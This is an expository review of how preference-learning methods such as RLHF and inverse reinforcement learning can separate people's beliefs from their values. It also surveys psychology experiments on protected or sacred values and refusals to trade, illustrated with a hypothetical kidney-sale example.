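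Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because large expectations make the rewards harder to detect. Learning sped up again when all the walks ended in the same cell, because the expectations then cancelled. This helped most when the values were large.

The simulation shows that the method can work with a finite amount of data, but the test was easy because the simulated people chose according to exactly the formula that the learner was fitting. It also used 15,000 comparisons for only 25 cells, which would take one person about 42 hours at ten seconds each. A neural network might need fewer because it could share what it learns between similar states, but Marklund and Van Roy's experiment used a separate number for every cell.

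### Inferring beliefs from actions

Earlier researchers tried to infer people's beliefs from their actions, without asking them to judge clips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for choosers who lack information or act inconsistently. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) first estimated how a person thinks the world responds to their actions, then used that estimate to infer what the person wanted.

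Economists have worked on the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts available from observed behaviour. By their formula, a problem with 25 states and five possible actions has 3,226 unknowns, most of them beliefs about what each action leads to. A perfect record of how often the person takes each action in each state contains only 100 numbers.

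Economists usually handle this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption rules out the possibility that Ana is mistaken. Another solution is to study people whose goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues, who inferred what professional tennis players believe about the effects of serving in different directions. The researchers could assume that a server wants to win the game, whereas preference learning from moral choices has to infer what people want. A third solution is to observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the person's rewards up to a constant, but only if the person understands both environments.

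Bayesian methods estimate everything at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to language models that play repeated games. It starts with a prior probability for each possible set of preferences *θ* and each set of behavioural traits *ψ*, such as how heavily the model discounts the future. It then multiplies the priors by the probability of every observed action *a_t* in its situation *s_t*:

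$$P(\theta, \psi \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta)\, P(\psi) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta, \psi)$$

The result shows how uncertain the preferences remain once we allow for different ways of making decisions. But the method takes the rules of the game and the partner's strategy as given, so it does not test for false beliefs about them. Adding such beliefs to *ψ* would not be enough to explain Ana's vote, because explanations that predict the same votes would keep their prior odds relative to each other.

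### Beliefs about who will act

A person's expectations about the future depend partly on how they think the world works and partly on what they think the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies expectations about the agent. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training an AI system on people's preferences. The paper's example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who expects a perfect driver will prefer the cliff road, but if training then produces an imperfect driver, the car may drive off the cliff.

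Their model keeps the sum of advantages from Knox and colleagues but calculates it for the driver that the person imagines rather than the best possible one. They also prove that, in a simplified setting without random choices, an error of *δ* in the believed value of one action lowers the agent's expected total reward by at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 2 lowers the expected total by at most 20.

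In a simulation with an agent that sometimes acted at random, feedback usually worked better when the simulated judge giving it had accurate beliefs about the agent, but not always. When the agent acted at random half the time, feedback from a judge who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 when the judge assumed a perfect agent. When the agent acted at random only a tenth of the time, feedback from the judge who assumed a perfect agent led to the higher average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

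Dandekar and colleagues then ran an experiment with people, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. One group watched an introductory video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the traffic laws, one watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and one watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group.

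People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (*p* = 0.015). The difference was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to give the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

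Because people were assigned to groups at random, the two groups probably differed little in how much they cared about safety and speed. Watching one video changed their choices, presumably by changing how they expected the car to behave. This is good evidence that beliefs affect the preferences people give as feedback. But Dandekar and colleagues did not try to recover a shared goal from the two groups' choices, which would have tested with people what Marklund and Van Roy tested in simulation.

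*SP3O* (2026) takes a related approach, assuming that people understand how events unfold under the policy they are judging, but not that they know the best possible policy. This assumption is weaker than the one behind regret-based models, but it still requires people's beliefs about the policy they are judging to be correct.

### Trying the method on kidney sales

Ana and Ben voted identically, but a choice between two clips could tell them apart. In one, a woman sells a kidney, and in the other she gives it away. Both end with the recipient recovered and the woman equally healthy and equally well off. If Ana and Ben accept that the endings are the same, their expectations about consequences don't favor either clip. Ana has no other reason to prefer one, so she picks each half the time. Ben counts the sale itself as a loss of 8, so he picks the gift more than 999 times in 1,000.

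It is hard to get people to agree that the endings are the same. In the grid, both simulated people can see which cell the robot is in. But Dov, who is certain that payment destroys voluntary donation, would say that the clip with the sale ends in a worse world, even if nothing on the screen shows it. If the learner treats the two endings as one state, it will record his forecast as a dislike of the sale itself and fail to distinguish him from Carla. Moral disputes are often partly about consequences, so they rarely involve options that everyone agrees will turn out the same. A researcher could ask people to assume equal consequences, but would then have to check that they did.

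People also care about some things they cannot observe. Marklund and Van Roy call it a strong assumption that rewards depend only on states the person can observe. Ana, for example, sees a poor woman accept money and has to judge whether this is exploitation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) covers people who form beliefs about hidden features from what they observe. It shows how to infer their values, sometimes without ambiguity, if the learner already knows exactly how they form those beliefs. In Ana's case, the learner would have to know how readily she infers exploitation from a sale, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

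Watching thousands of clips about kidney sales might also teach her enough to change her mind, but the bootstrapped model gives each person one fixed value function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a similar point about earlier methods, including those of Evans and Reddy and their colleagues, which assume that a person's way of choosing never changes. Marklund and Van Roy suggest letting the person's beliefs shift with each clip, but they leave this to future work.

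The alignment axiom requires the person to think that the events in a clip have only passing effects, so it fails when someone fears that those events will cause a permanent loss. Dov thinks that legal payment would end free donation for good. Someone who wants to protect an ancient forest may think that felling it would destroy it for good. The theorem does not apply to people with such beliefs.

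Carla breaks the reward axiom. Suppose a kidney sale has a reward of −1,000,000 but leads to an improvement in medicine worth 0.001 a year forever. As the discount on later years approaches zero, the improvement's total value grows without limit and eventually exceeds the loss. Anyone who satisfies the axiom must therefore accept the sale, however large the finite loss, but Carla would refuse. Dov would refuse a similar bargain that sacrificed free donation, so of our four opponents of payment, only Ana and Ben could have preferences of the kind the theorem describes.

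## Experiments in which people refuse to trade

Like the imaginary Carla and Dov, many real people say that no benefit would be great enough to make them give up certain things. Since the 1990s psychologists have offered such people money, peace or saved lives in return for those things. Most of these experiments tested how firm the refusals were, and a few also collected people's reasons.

### Rules about action

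Baron and Spranca view protected values as rules about action, and from this they predicted that people who hold them would show quantity insensitivity, meaning that the amount lost should matter little to them. Someone with a rule against felling old-growth forest breaks it whether they fell one acre or five, whereas someone who cares about how much forest survives should mind losing five acres more than losing one.

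People with protected values can also be expected to care about their own part in a wrong, even when it makes no difference to the outcome. Baron and Spranca called this agent relativity. Lim and Baron list some statements that tested it. In one, respondents judged whether they had a stronger duty to stop their own government from doing something than to stop a foreign one, given equal influence over both. Another concerned buying shares in a company that does the same thing. If the respondent doesn't buy the last share in a special offer, someone else will, and the purchase doesn't affect the price. Anyone who still thinks it wrong to buy must be objecting to taking part.

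The question about shares could in principle distinguish Carla from Dov. Carla thinks trading kidneys is wrong in itself, so she should refuse a share in a company that does it. Dov wants to protect free donation, and buying a share that a stranger would otherwise buy does it no further harm, so he has no obvious reason to refuse.

Baron and Spranca also expected people to treat a protected value as a moral obligation, to feel angry at the thought of trading it, and to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade-off is necessary. For example, an opponent of logging might insist that a town can keep both its forest and its sawmill jobs. In five studies, each predicted property correlated with refusal to trade.

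Denial makes it hard to separate values from beliefs, because the value may be producing the belief. Carla might say that payment would not yield more transplants only because this makes her refusal easier to live with. A learner that took her forecast at face value would infer that evidence about transplants could change her mind.

Lim and Baron looked for the same properties in other cultures. In 1996 they gave a questionnaire about 20 actions to students in three countries and compared the answers of 58 Malaysians, 90 Singaporeans and 66 Americans. The properties appeared in all three countries, although the students differed in which values they protected. Lim and Baron concluded that neither posturing nor simple strength of feeling explained the results. But all the students could answer in English, and the Asian students came mainly from prestigious universities, so the samples were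 less varied than the choice of countries suggests.

Quantity insensitivity is the weakest of these signs of a moral rule, because it also occurs when people aren't following one. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, observed that people often judge how important a good is and ignore how much of it is at stake. In surveys that Iliev and colleagues describe, people would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one, though presumably few of them were following a moral rule about lakes.

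### Harm by acting and harm by doing nothing

If protected values are rules against harmful acts, the people who hold them should be especially reluctant to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one. Omission bias is psychologists' term for preferring harm through inaction to equal or lesser harm through action. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, tested for it with hypothetical problems. In one problem, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but cause 2 species downstream to die out. Respondents decided whether to open the dam, then gave the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open it.

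Someone who cares only about the number of surviving species should open the dam if doing so would kill up to 19 species. Some respondents would not open it if doing so would kill even one. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron found more omission bias among people who held a protected value for whatever was at stake. In two of the experiments, these people also showed a weak tendency to disregard the number of harmful acts.

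People who refuse to open the dam may have reasons other than a rule against killing fish. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) describe an unpublished study in which they replicated the bias and asked participants to explain their answers. In one problem, participants could save 1,000 square miles of old-growth forest from logging by giving up 100 square miles of a national park. Those who declined often said that the park might have historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to defend national parks from loggers. They rarely said that the harmful act itself was forbidden. Those who thought the park might be special had not accepted that the two forests were equivalent, which is partly a disagreement about the facts.

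Tanner and Medin also thought that the usual question made omission bias easy to express and the opposite bias hard. Few people would volunteer to sacrifice 25 species to save 20, however strongly they felt they must act. In their main experiment, 78 undergraduates therefore chose between acting and not acting when both had the same expected result. In one of the four scenarios, contaminated water threatened the health of 720 children. One option would protect 240 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of protecting all 720 and a two-thirds chance of protecting none. Vaccination was the certain option for some participants and the gamble for others. Some participants read the outcomes in terms of children saved, and others in terms of children harmed.

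People usually prefer a certain option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. Participants with few protected values followed this pattern, but those with many mostly chose to act, whatever the wording.

| Wording | Result of acting | Chose to act: few protected values | Chose to act: many protected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Certain | 69% | 80% |
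| Saved | A gamble | 13% | 56% |
| Harmed | Certain | 31% | 69% |
| Harmed | A gamble | 69% | 58% |

Only 21 participants had few protected values and 31 had many, and each saw one of the four versions, so some percentages come from about five people answering four problems each.

The finding conflicts less with Ritov and Baron's than the paper's title suggests, because the two teams measured protected values differently. Ritov and Baron used the usual test, which is whether people consider a harmful act unacceptable however great the benefits. Tanner and Medin counted participants as holding a protected value if they said that people should take a protective action, such as vaccinating the children, however small the benefits. Participants who said this also tended to choose the protective action, which is hardly surprising. Both results fit the idea that protected values are rules, since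 a rule can require an action as well as forbid one. When Tanner and Medin's participants chose to act, they cited a moral obligation to do so in 37% of cases.

*Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) posed a more serious challenge. Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates the problems about the dam and the forest, and one about a food convoy during a famine. Sending the convoy to a larger refugee camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 would die in the camp it was heading for. Half the students gave a threshold, as in Ritov and Baron's experiments. The others answered yes or no at five levels of harm, such as whether they would open the dam if this killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18.

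Students who held more protected values accepted less harm from acting when asked the threshold question (*r* = −0.57), but more when asked the series of questions (*r* = 0.38). The difference appeared in all three problems, although it was not statistically reliable in the famine problem.

Bartels and Medin think that asking people for a threshold makes them consider whether they should act at all, while giving them a series of numbers suggests that some trade is appropriate and that the task is to find a good one. They borrow an analogy from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The owner of an heirloom may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for the heirloom.

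But their score measures sensitivity to numbers poorly. A student who would open the dam however many species were lost says yes five times and gets the highest score, as does one who weighs 18 species against 20. Baron pointed out that the extreme scores may reflect a pure preference for acting or for not acting. Some of the apparently sensitive students may therefore have felt bound to act, as many of Tanner and Medin's participants did. Still, a learner trained on answers in only one format would wrongly predict how the same people would answer in the other.

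Bartels (2008) found that moral judgments also depend on how the options are presented. When people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both possible decisions together, it depended on the total harm and no longer on whether someone caused the harm or merely allowed it. Most preference learning uses side-by-side comparisons, so it may record less attachment to moral rules than the same people would show when judging one option at a time.

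### An auction for signed statements

The trades in all these studies were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by refusing. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered real money in *The price of your soul*. They could not ethically pay anyone to violate a serious moral value, so they paid people to sign statements that contradicted their own values.

The 43 participants saw 62 pairs of opposing statements and chose the statement in each pair that described them. The topics ranged from a preference for Coke or Pepsi to belief in God and willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants then learned that they could sell any of their choices. For each choice, they either named a price between $1 and $100 or opted out. A roll of two ten-sided dice set the offer. If the offer was higher than the price, the participant received the amount offered and had to sign the opposite statement.

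Under these rules, participants could not get more money by asking for more than they would really accept, and they could lose a worthwhile sale, so they had a reason to name their true minimum. On average they put 59% of their choices up for sale, but individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. Most either asked for $1 or opted out. Berns and colleagues classified a choice as sacred if the participant kept it out of the auction.

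Participants sold their choices more often than they had said they would when the offer was hypothetical. This suggests that people overstate their refusals, but the two offers differed in more than whether the money was real. For example, the hypothetical offer required a person to disavow belief in God for life, while the auction required only a signature.

Six to 14 months later, 28 of the 32 participants whose brains had been scanned completed a follow-up survey. They went through the pairs again and explained each choice by picking "right and wrong", "costs and benefits" or "neither". They picked "right and wrong" for 73.2% of the choices they had refused to sell and 27.8% of those they had been willing to sell. Some may have forgotten by then what they were thinking during the auction.

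Their sacred choices were 96.4% consistent with the originals, and significantly more stable than their other choices. This is good evidence that people kept the same values even after so long. But the follow-up survey did not repeat the auction, so it provides no direct evidence that they would have turned down the money again.

The scans took place before participants knew about the auction. Participants first read the statements one at a time while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked their brain activity. Berns and colleagues reasoned that if people weigh sacred values like other goods, statements about those values should produce the most activity in brain areas that calculate worth. If people instead retrieve sacred values as rules, the activity should appear in areas that handle right and wrong or store rules.

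The researchers used the reasons participants gave in the follow-up survey to find brain areas that respond to each kind of thinking. The left temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active during choices that participants explained by right and wrong. Parts of the parietal lobes and the orbitofrontal cortex were more active during choices they explained by costs and benefits. While participants were only reading the statements, those they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, and those they later offered for sale produced more in the parietal areas. The statements they refused to sell also produced more activity in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules.

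Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules rather than calculating their worth. They ruled out some simpler explanations, such as that participants were just recalling that murder is illegal. The prefrontal difference remained when they excluded statements about matters governed by law.

The conclusion still depends on inferring a kind of thinking from where brain activity occurs, and one region can serve several purposes. The temporoparietal junction is also active when people consider what others believe. Sold statements did not produce significantly more activity than unsold ones in the orbitofrontal cortex, or in two other areas that Berns and colleagues had expected to calculate worth. Even if people retrieve a rule, they may have adopted it because of its consequences. Dov could have decided years ago that payment destroys free donation and now simply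 remember that payment is wrong.

Because of the $100 ceiling, the researchers can't tell people who have no price from people whose price is above $100. If Ben's price for disowning his dislike of organ sales were $5,000, he would opt out, and the researchers would count his view as sacred along with Carla's. Berns and colleagues reply that fewer people asked for amounts closer to $100, so a higher limit would have made little difference. But those amounts come only from people who were willing to sell for $100 or less, so they don't show how many of those who opted out would have accepted $5,000.

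The real incentive was also much smaller than $100, because participants received the average of their results over all the items. Selling one of 62 statements for $100 would have added only about $1.60 to their payment. Most people will turn down $1.60 to avoid signing something they find distasteful. But signing didn't commit anyone to doing anything, and Berns and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most participants did not sell everything.

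Some people may have refused more out of honesty than because of the value in the statement. Ana, who opposes kidney payments only because she fears exploitation, might still refuse to sign a statement that she supports them, because it would be a lie.

### Money and symbols in peace deals

Laboratory experiments with students or small payments may reveal little about values that people are ready to fight for. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) therefore surveyed people with a direct stake in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

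All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some ruled it out no matter how great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% ruled out giving up part of the Land of Israel whatever the benefit. About 80% of the refugees took the same position on the right of return to their former homes, as did 54% of the students on both that right and Jerusalem.

Ginges and colleagues randomly divided each group into thirds. One third reacted to a basic two-state deal, another to the same deal with an added benefit, and the last to the basic deal with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group considered two sets of deals, and the table shows one set per group.

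| Participants | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel renounces what it considers its sacred right to the West Bank |
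| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces what it considers its sacred right to the West Bank |

Settlers and students without a protected value reacted as an economist would expect, with less anger and less support for violence when the deal included an added benefit. Participants with a protected value reacted with more of both. One of the settlers' deals offered a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism instead of money, and this too hardened the opposition of those with a protected value.

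Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with protected values. They roughly halved the odds that students would react to the deal with intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. If 30% of students would otherwise have been intensely angry, halving the odds would reduce that to about 18%. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters.

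Ginges and colleagues designed the concessions to add nothing practical. The settlers' basic deal already kept all refugees out of Israel, for example, so no fewer would come if the Palestinians also gave up their claim. But a settler might have expected the gesture to make peace more secure, which would be a practical benefit. The researchers checked, and the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed. This makes it more likely that the gesture mattered in itself. Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad similarly said in a 2006 interview that an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 would have to come before negotiations over the right of return.

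The reactions to symbolic concessions also show that people who refuse all material benefits may still accept some deals. Here too, people found a tragic trade-off easier to accept than a taboo one. But the deals were hypothetical and the participants reported their own feelings, so the experiments do not establish what people would do if their leaders signed such an agreement. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the predicted direction.

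### Rewards and sanctions in Iran

The values at stake between Israelis and Palestinians have a long history. Iran's nuclear programme is a much newer cause, but Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, found that it had also become sacred to some Iranians. Adding money to a deal to end the programme made these Iranians disapprove of the deal more. However, the sample was small, and the questions did not distinguish nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

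Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, ran a larger online study in which they asked 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. About 14% of the first group and 13% of the second said Iran should not give up the programme no matter how great the benefits. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. Some participants saw a version in which Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others saw one in which Iran would face further sanctions if it refused.

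The reward and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers analysed them together. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either one to the deal lowered approval (*p* = 0.041, one-tailed) and led them to predict more anger among Iranians (*p* = 0.013). Other participants reacted about the same to all versions of the deal. Unlike the settlers and students without protected values, they did not view the deal more favourably when it included money.

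An offer of $40 billion might also make people suspect a trick. Someone who rejected the deal for that reason would be acting on a factual belief about the other side, which better information could correct. Dehghani and colleagues therefore asked participants how misleading they thought the deal was. Adjusting for their answers did not change the results, so suspicion probably does not explain why the incentives backfired.

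Other factual beliefs did differ from what the designers of sanctions would expect. People inside Iran who held the programme sacred thought that sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them more than they would hurt Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Participants in general were also more likely to say that Iran needed nuclear energy to be treated with respect than to say that it needed nuclear weapons for this. For some of them, respect may be the end and nuclear energy a means to it. A person could hold nuclear energy sacred and still give it up once convinced that it brings Iran no respect.

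Incentives did not backfire for nuclear weapons, even among people who held them sacred. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy has closer ties to national sovereignty and religion, and note that many Iranian religious leaders have declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But only 75 participants held weapons sacred, compared with 193 for energy, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect. When the effects of incentives on the two issues were compared directly, the difference fell short of significance for anger (*p* = 0.067), and there was no sign of a difference for approval (*p* = 0.55). We can't conclude from this study that people treat the two issues differently, and we can't safely assume that incentives will backfire whenever someone refuses to trade at any price.

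The Iranian studies extend the Israeli–Palestinian study's finding to another country and to threats as well as rewards. But Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on all three studies, so the Iranian ones are not independent replications.

Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, builds on this research with a theory of "devoted actors", people whose personal identity has fused with that of their group and who hold its ideals sacred. Atran argues that such people will fight on against overwhelming odds and that harsher consequences for violence are unlikely to deter them. For example, Atran attributes Britain's decision in May 1940 not to negotiate with Germany, despite bleak military prospects, largely to the British people's deep commitment to their liberal culture.

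Atran also considers that Britain may have refused because it could not trust Germany to keep a bargain. A leader who believed this could reject generous terms without holding anything sacred. The historical record contains only the one decision, made under the beliefs British leaders actually had, so it poses the same problem as Ana's and Ben's votes.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals commonly included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These valuations are for whole groups, so a minority in either group could still refuse a deal at any price even if the group favoured it.

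### What Carla and Dov have in common

If Berns and colleagues offered Carla and Dov $100 to sign a statement supporting legal payment for kidneys, both would probably opt out. Raising the maximum offer to $1 million might reveal Ben's price, but it would not show why Carla and Dov still refused.

Adding money to a proposed kidney market might even make both of them angrier. Carla would see it as another attempt to put a price on the human body, and Dov would see it as a bribe to give up free donation. A learner that observed their refusals and anger could reasonably predict that neither would accept a better offer. But these observations would not show that Dov's opposition depends on a forecast, because none of the offers changed his certainty that payment would end free donation.

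## How choice models handle a refusal at any price

Carla will not accept legal payment for kidneys, whatever it might achieve. The standard choice model can't represent this, because in it a large enough benefit outweighs any finite objection. If an analyst fits the model to Carla's answers, the result implies that some benefit would be large enough to win her acceptance, though she never named one.

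### When no finite weight fits best

Let *w* be everything a person counts against payment, so that *w* = *pc* + *k*. For Ana and Ben, *w* is 9. The Bradley–Terry model then makes the chance of accepting a benefit *b*

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - w)}}$$

Suppose a researcher offers Carla benefits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and she refuses all five. The best estimate of *w* should be the value that makes those refusals most probable.

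| Weight *w* | Probability of five refusals |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43% |
| 12 | 86% |
| 15 | 99.2% |
| 20 | 99.995% |

The probability rises with every increase in *w* but never reaches 100%, so no finite value of *w* is best. Statisticians call this separation. Fitting software may report an error or return a large number that depends mainly on its stopping rule.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. In a common version, the analyst picks a number *σ* and maximises

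$$\sum_i \ln P(\text{refuse } b_i) - \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A larger *σ* means a milder penalty. If *σ* is 10, the best estimate of *w* is 12.2, and if *σ* is 100, it is 16.5. With either estimate, the model predicts that Carla would probably refuse all five original offers. But for an offer of 15, it gives a 94% chance of acceptance with the first estimate and 18% with the second. This difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of *σ*, since Carla's answers are the same in both cases.

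Higher offers do not solve the problem. If Carla also refuses an offer of 100, the estimate with *σ* at 10 jumps to 96.6, and the model gives her a 97% chance of accepting the offer she just refused. A milder penalty avoids this absurd result but still produces a finite price above 100.

Ana and Ben are more likely than not to accept when the benefit is above 9, while Carla and Dov refuse whatever the benefit. Carla refuses because of *k*, her objection to the sale itself, and Dov refuses because of *pc*, the harm he expects. Their refusals are identical, so their estimates of *w* are too, and both grow without limit. Price questions can therefore show that someone has a protected value, but not whether that value is an end.

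### Rules instead of weights

An analyst can instead assume that the person follows a rule. Under a lexicographic preference, a person ranks options as a dictionary orders words, turning to the second letter only when the first letters match. If *h* measures how well an option respects the protected value and *m* measures everything else, the person prefers A to B when

$$h_A > h_B, \quad \text{or} \quad h_A = h_B \ \text{ and } \ m_A > m_B$$

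This represents Carla's refusal exactly, since a single kidney sale lowers *h* and no gain in *m* can make up for it. But it also implies that she would give up everything else she cares about to prevent one sale.

A threshold model is less extreme. The person rules out any option that falls below some minimum *θ* on the protected value and trades normally among the rest:

$$V = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } h \geq \theta \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

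With the threshold at zero sales, Carla rejects every kidney market. She does not have to spend her savings on stopping other people's sales, as long as *h* counts only sales she takes part in or votes for.

A threshold also suits Dov better than an infinite weight. If losing free donation counted as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would make payment unacceptable, and no realistic evidence could reassure him. If he instead rejected payment only while its chance of ending free donation exceeded, say, 5%, a trial showing a lower chance could change his mind.

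However, for any finite set of questions, a large enough finite weight can reproduce all the choices that either rule predicts. Suppose that no two options in a survey differ by more than $1 million in money. A person who counts each kidney sale as a loss of $1,000,001 will then choose exactly as a lexicographic person does. An offer of $2 million would distinguish the two, but a person who refused it could still have a finite weight of $2,000,001. Refusals can raise the lower limit on someone's price, but they can never show that no price exists. An acceptance is more informative, because a person who follows the rule without error never accepts.

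### A charge for taboo trade-offs

Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, kept the ordinary weights and added a charge for the act of trading. Their score for a policy, compared with leaving things as they are, is

$$V = \sum_m \beta_m x_m + \tau I$$

Here *x_m* is the change in attribute *m* and *β_m* is that attribute's weight. *I* equals 1 if the policy worsens something sacred and improves something ordinary, and 0 otherwise. If people dislike such exchanges, *τ* is negative. This penalty applies in only one direction because people who object to giving up lives for money seldom object to giving up money for lives.

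In one study, 99 Dutch car commuters voted on 16 imaginary transport plans. Each plan raised or lowered the yearly car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries nationwide by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year. Nine of the plans involved a taboo trade-off.

The estimated penalty was −0.44. One plan lowers tax and travel time but raises deaths and injuries. The two improvements add 1.05 and 0.57 to its score, and the two harms subtract 1.01 and 0.69. With the penalty, the plan scores −0.52, compared with 0.63 for the status quo, so the model predicts 24% support. Without the penalty, the same weights would predict 33%. Actual support was 29%.

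The evidence for the charge in this model is modest. The charge was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test but narrowly missed significance in a two-tailed one, and adding it reduced the average error in predicted support only from 3.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Chorus and colleagues also did not ask the commuters which attributes they considered sacred. The fit improved more when the charge could vary between people. One such model had an average charge of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53, which implies that about a third of people enjoy taboo trade-offs, though this is probably an artefact of assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

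Leaving the taboo penalty out of a model can distort its other weights. In the commuter study, the weights on injuries and deaths were at least 10% larger without it. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, found a bigger distortion in a study of 708 Dutch people choosing between health insurance policies. An ordinary model implied that people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 patients. With taboo penalties in the model, the figure fell to €0.57, because much of what had looked like concern for each additional life was aversion to trading lives for money at all.

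Ben's loss of 8 from the sale itself works like this charge, since it stays the same however many transplants payment makes possible. Ana's objection is a forecast, so it belongs among the consequences. A survey that states all the consequences could in principle separate the two. But respondents may imagine effects that the survey leaves out, as Chorus and colleagues acknowledge. If people expect such effects mainly from the taboo plans, the estimated charge will include the influence of that expectation.

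Carla does not fit the model, because in the model a large enough benefit outweighs any fixed charge. Chorus and colleagues intended this, and they mention an organ donation study by Howard that seems to support them. In that study, offering money made people less inclined to donate, but a much larger payment made them more inclined. A fixed charge of 5 would produce this pattern, since a payment worth 2 would leave a net loss of 3, and a payment worth 8 would leave a net gain of 3. The finding suggests that some people resemble Ben, but it doesn't rule out a minority like Carla, whose refusals would barely affect the average.

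### Constraints learned from behaviour

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to distinguish rules from weights. A robot that copies a careful driver should not start hitting pedestrians when its deliveries become more valuable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed learning prohibitions directly. They assume that the learner already knows the reward *R* of every possible path *ξ* and that the demonstrator usually picks high-reward paths. With a set of constraints *C*, the probability of a path is

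$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } C \text{ allows } \xi, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*Z(C)* is the sum, over all allowed paths, of *e* raised to each path's reward. Forbidding some paths makes this sum smaller, so every remaining path becomes more probable. The best constraint rules out the paths the demonstrator was most expected to take, without ruling out any path they actually took.

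Suppose a learner knows that Carla values the extra transplants enough to score legal payment 2 points above the ban if no rule forbids payment. Without such a rule, she should choose payment 88% of the time, and the chance that she refuses it five times in a row is about 1 in 41,500. If a rule does forbid payment, she is certain to refuse all five times. The refusals that earlier sent *w* towards infinity are therefore now strong evidence for a definite rule.

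But the learner could reach this conclusion only because it knew how much Carla values the transplants. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, and that methods of this kind generally avoid the ambiguity by assuming rewards are observable. A robot's designer can specify the reward for a short journey, but in preference learning the reward is part of what the learner has to discover.

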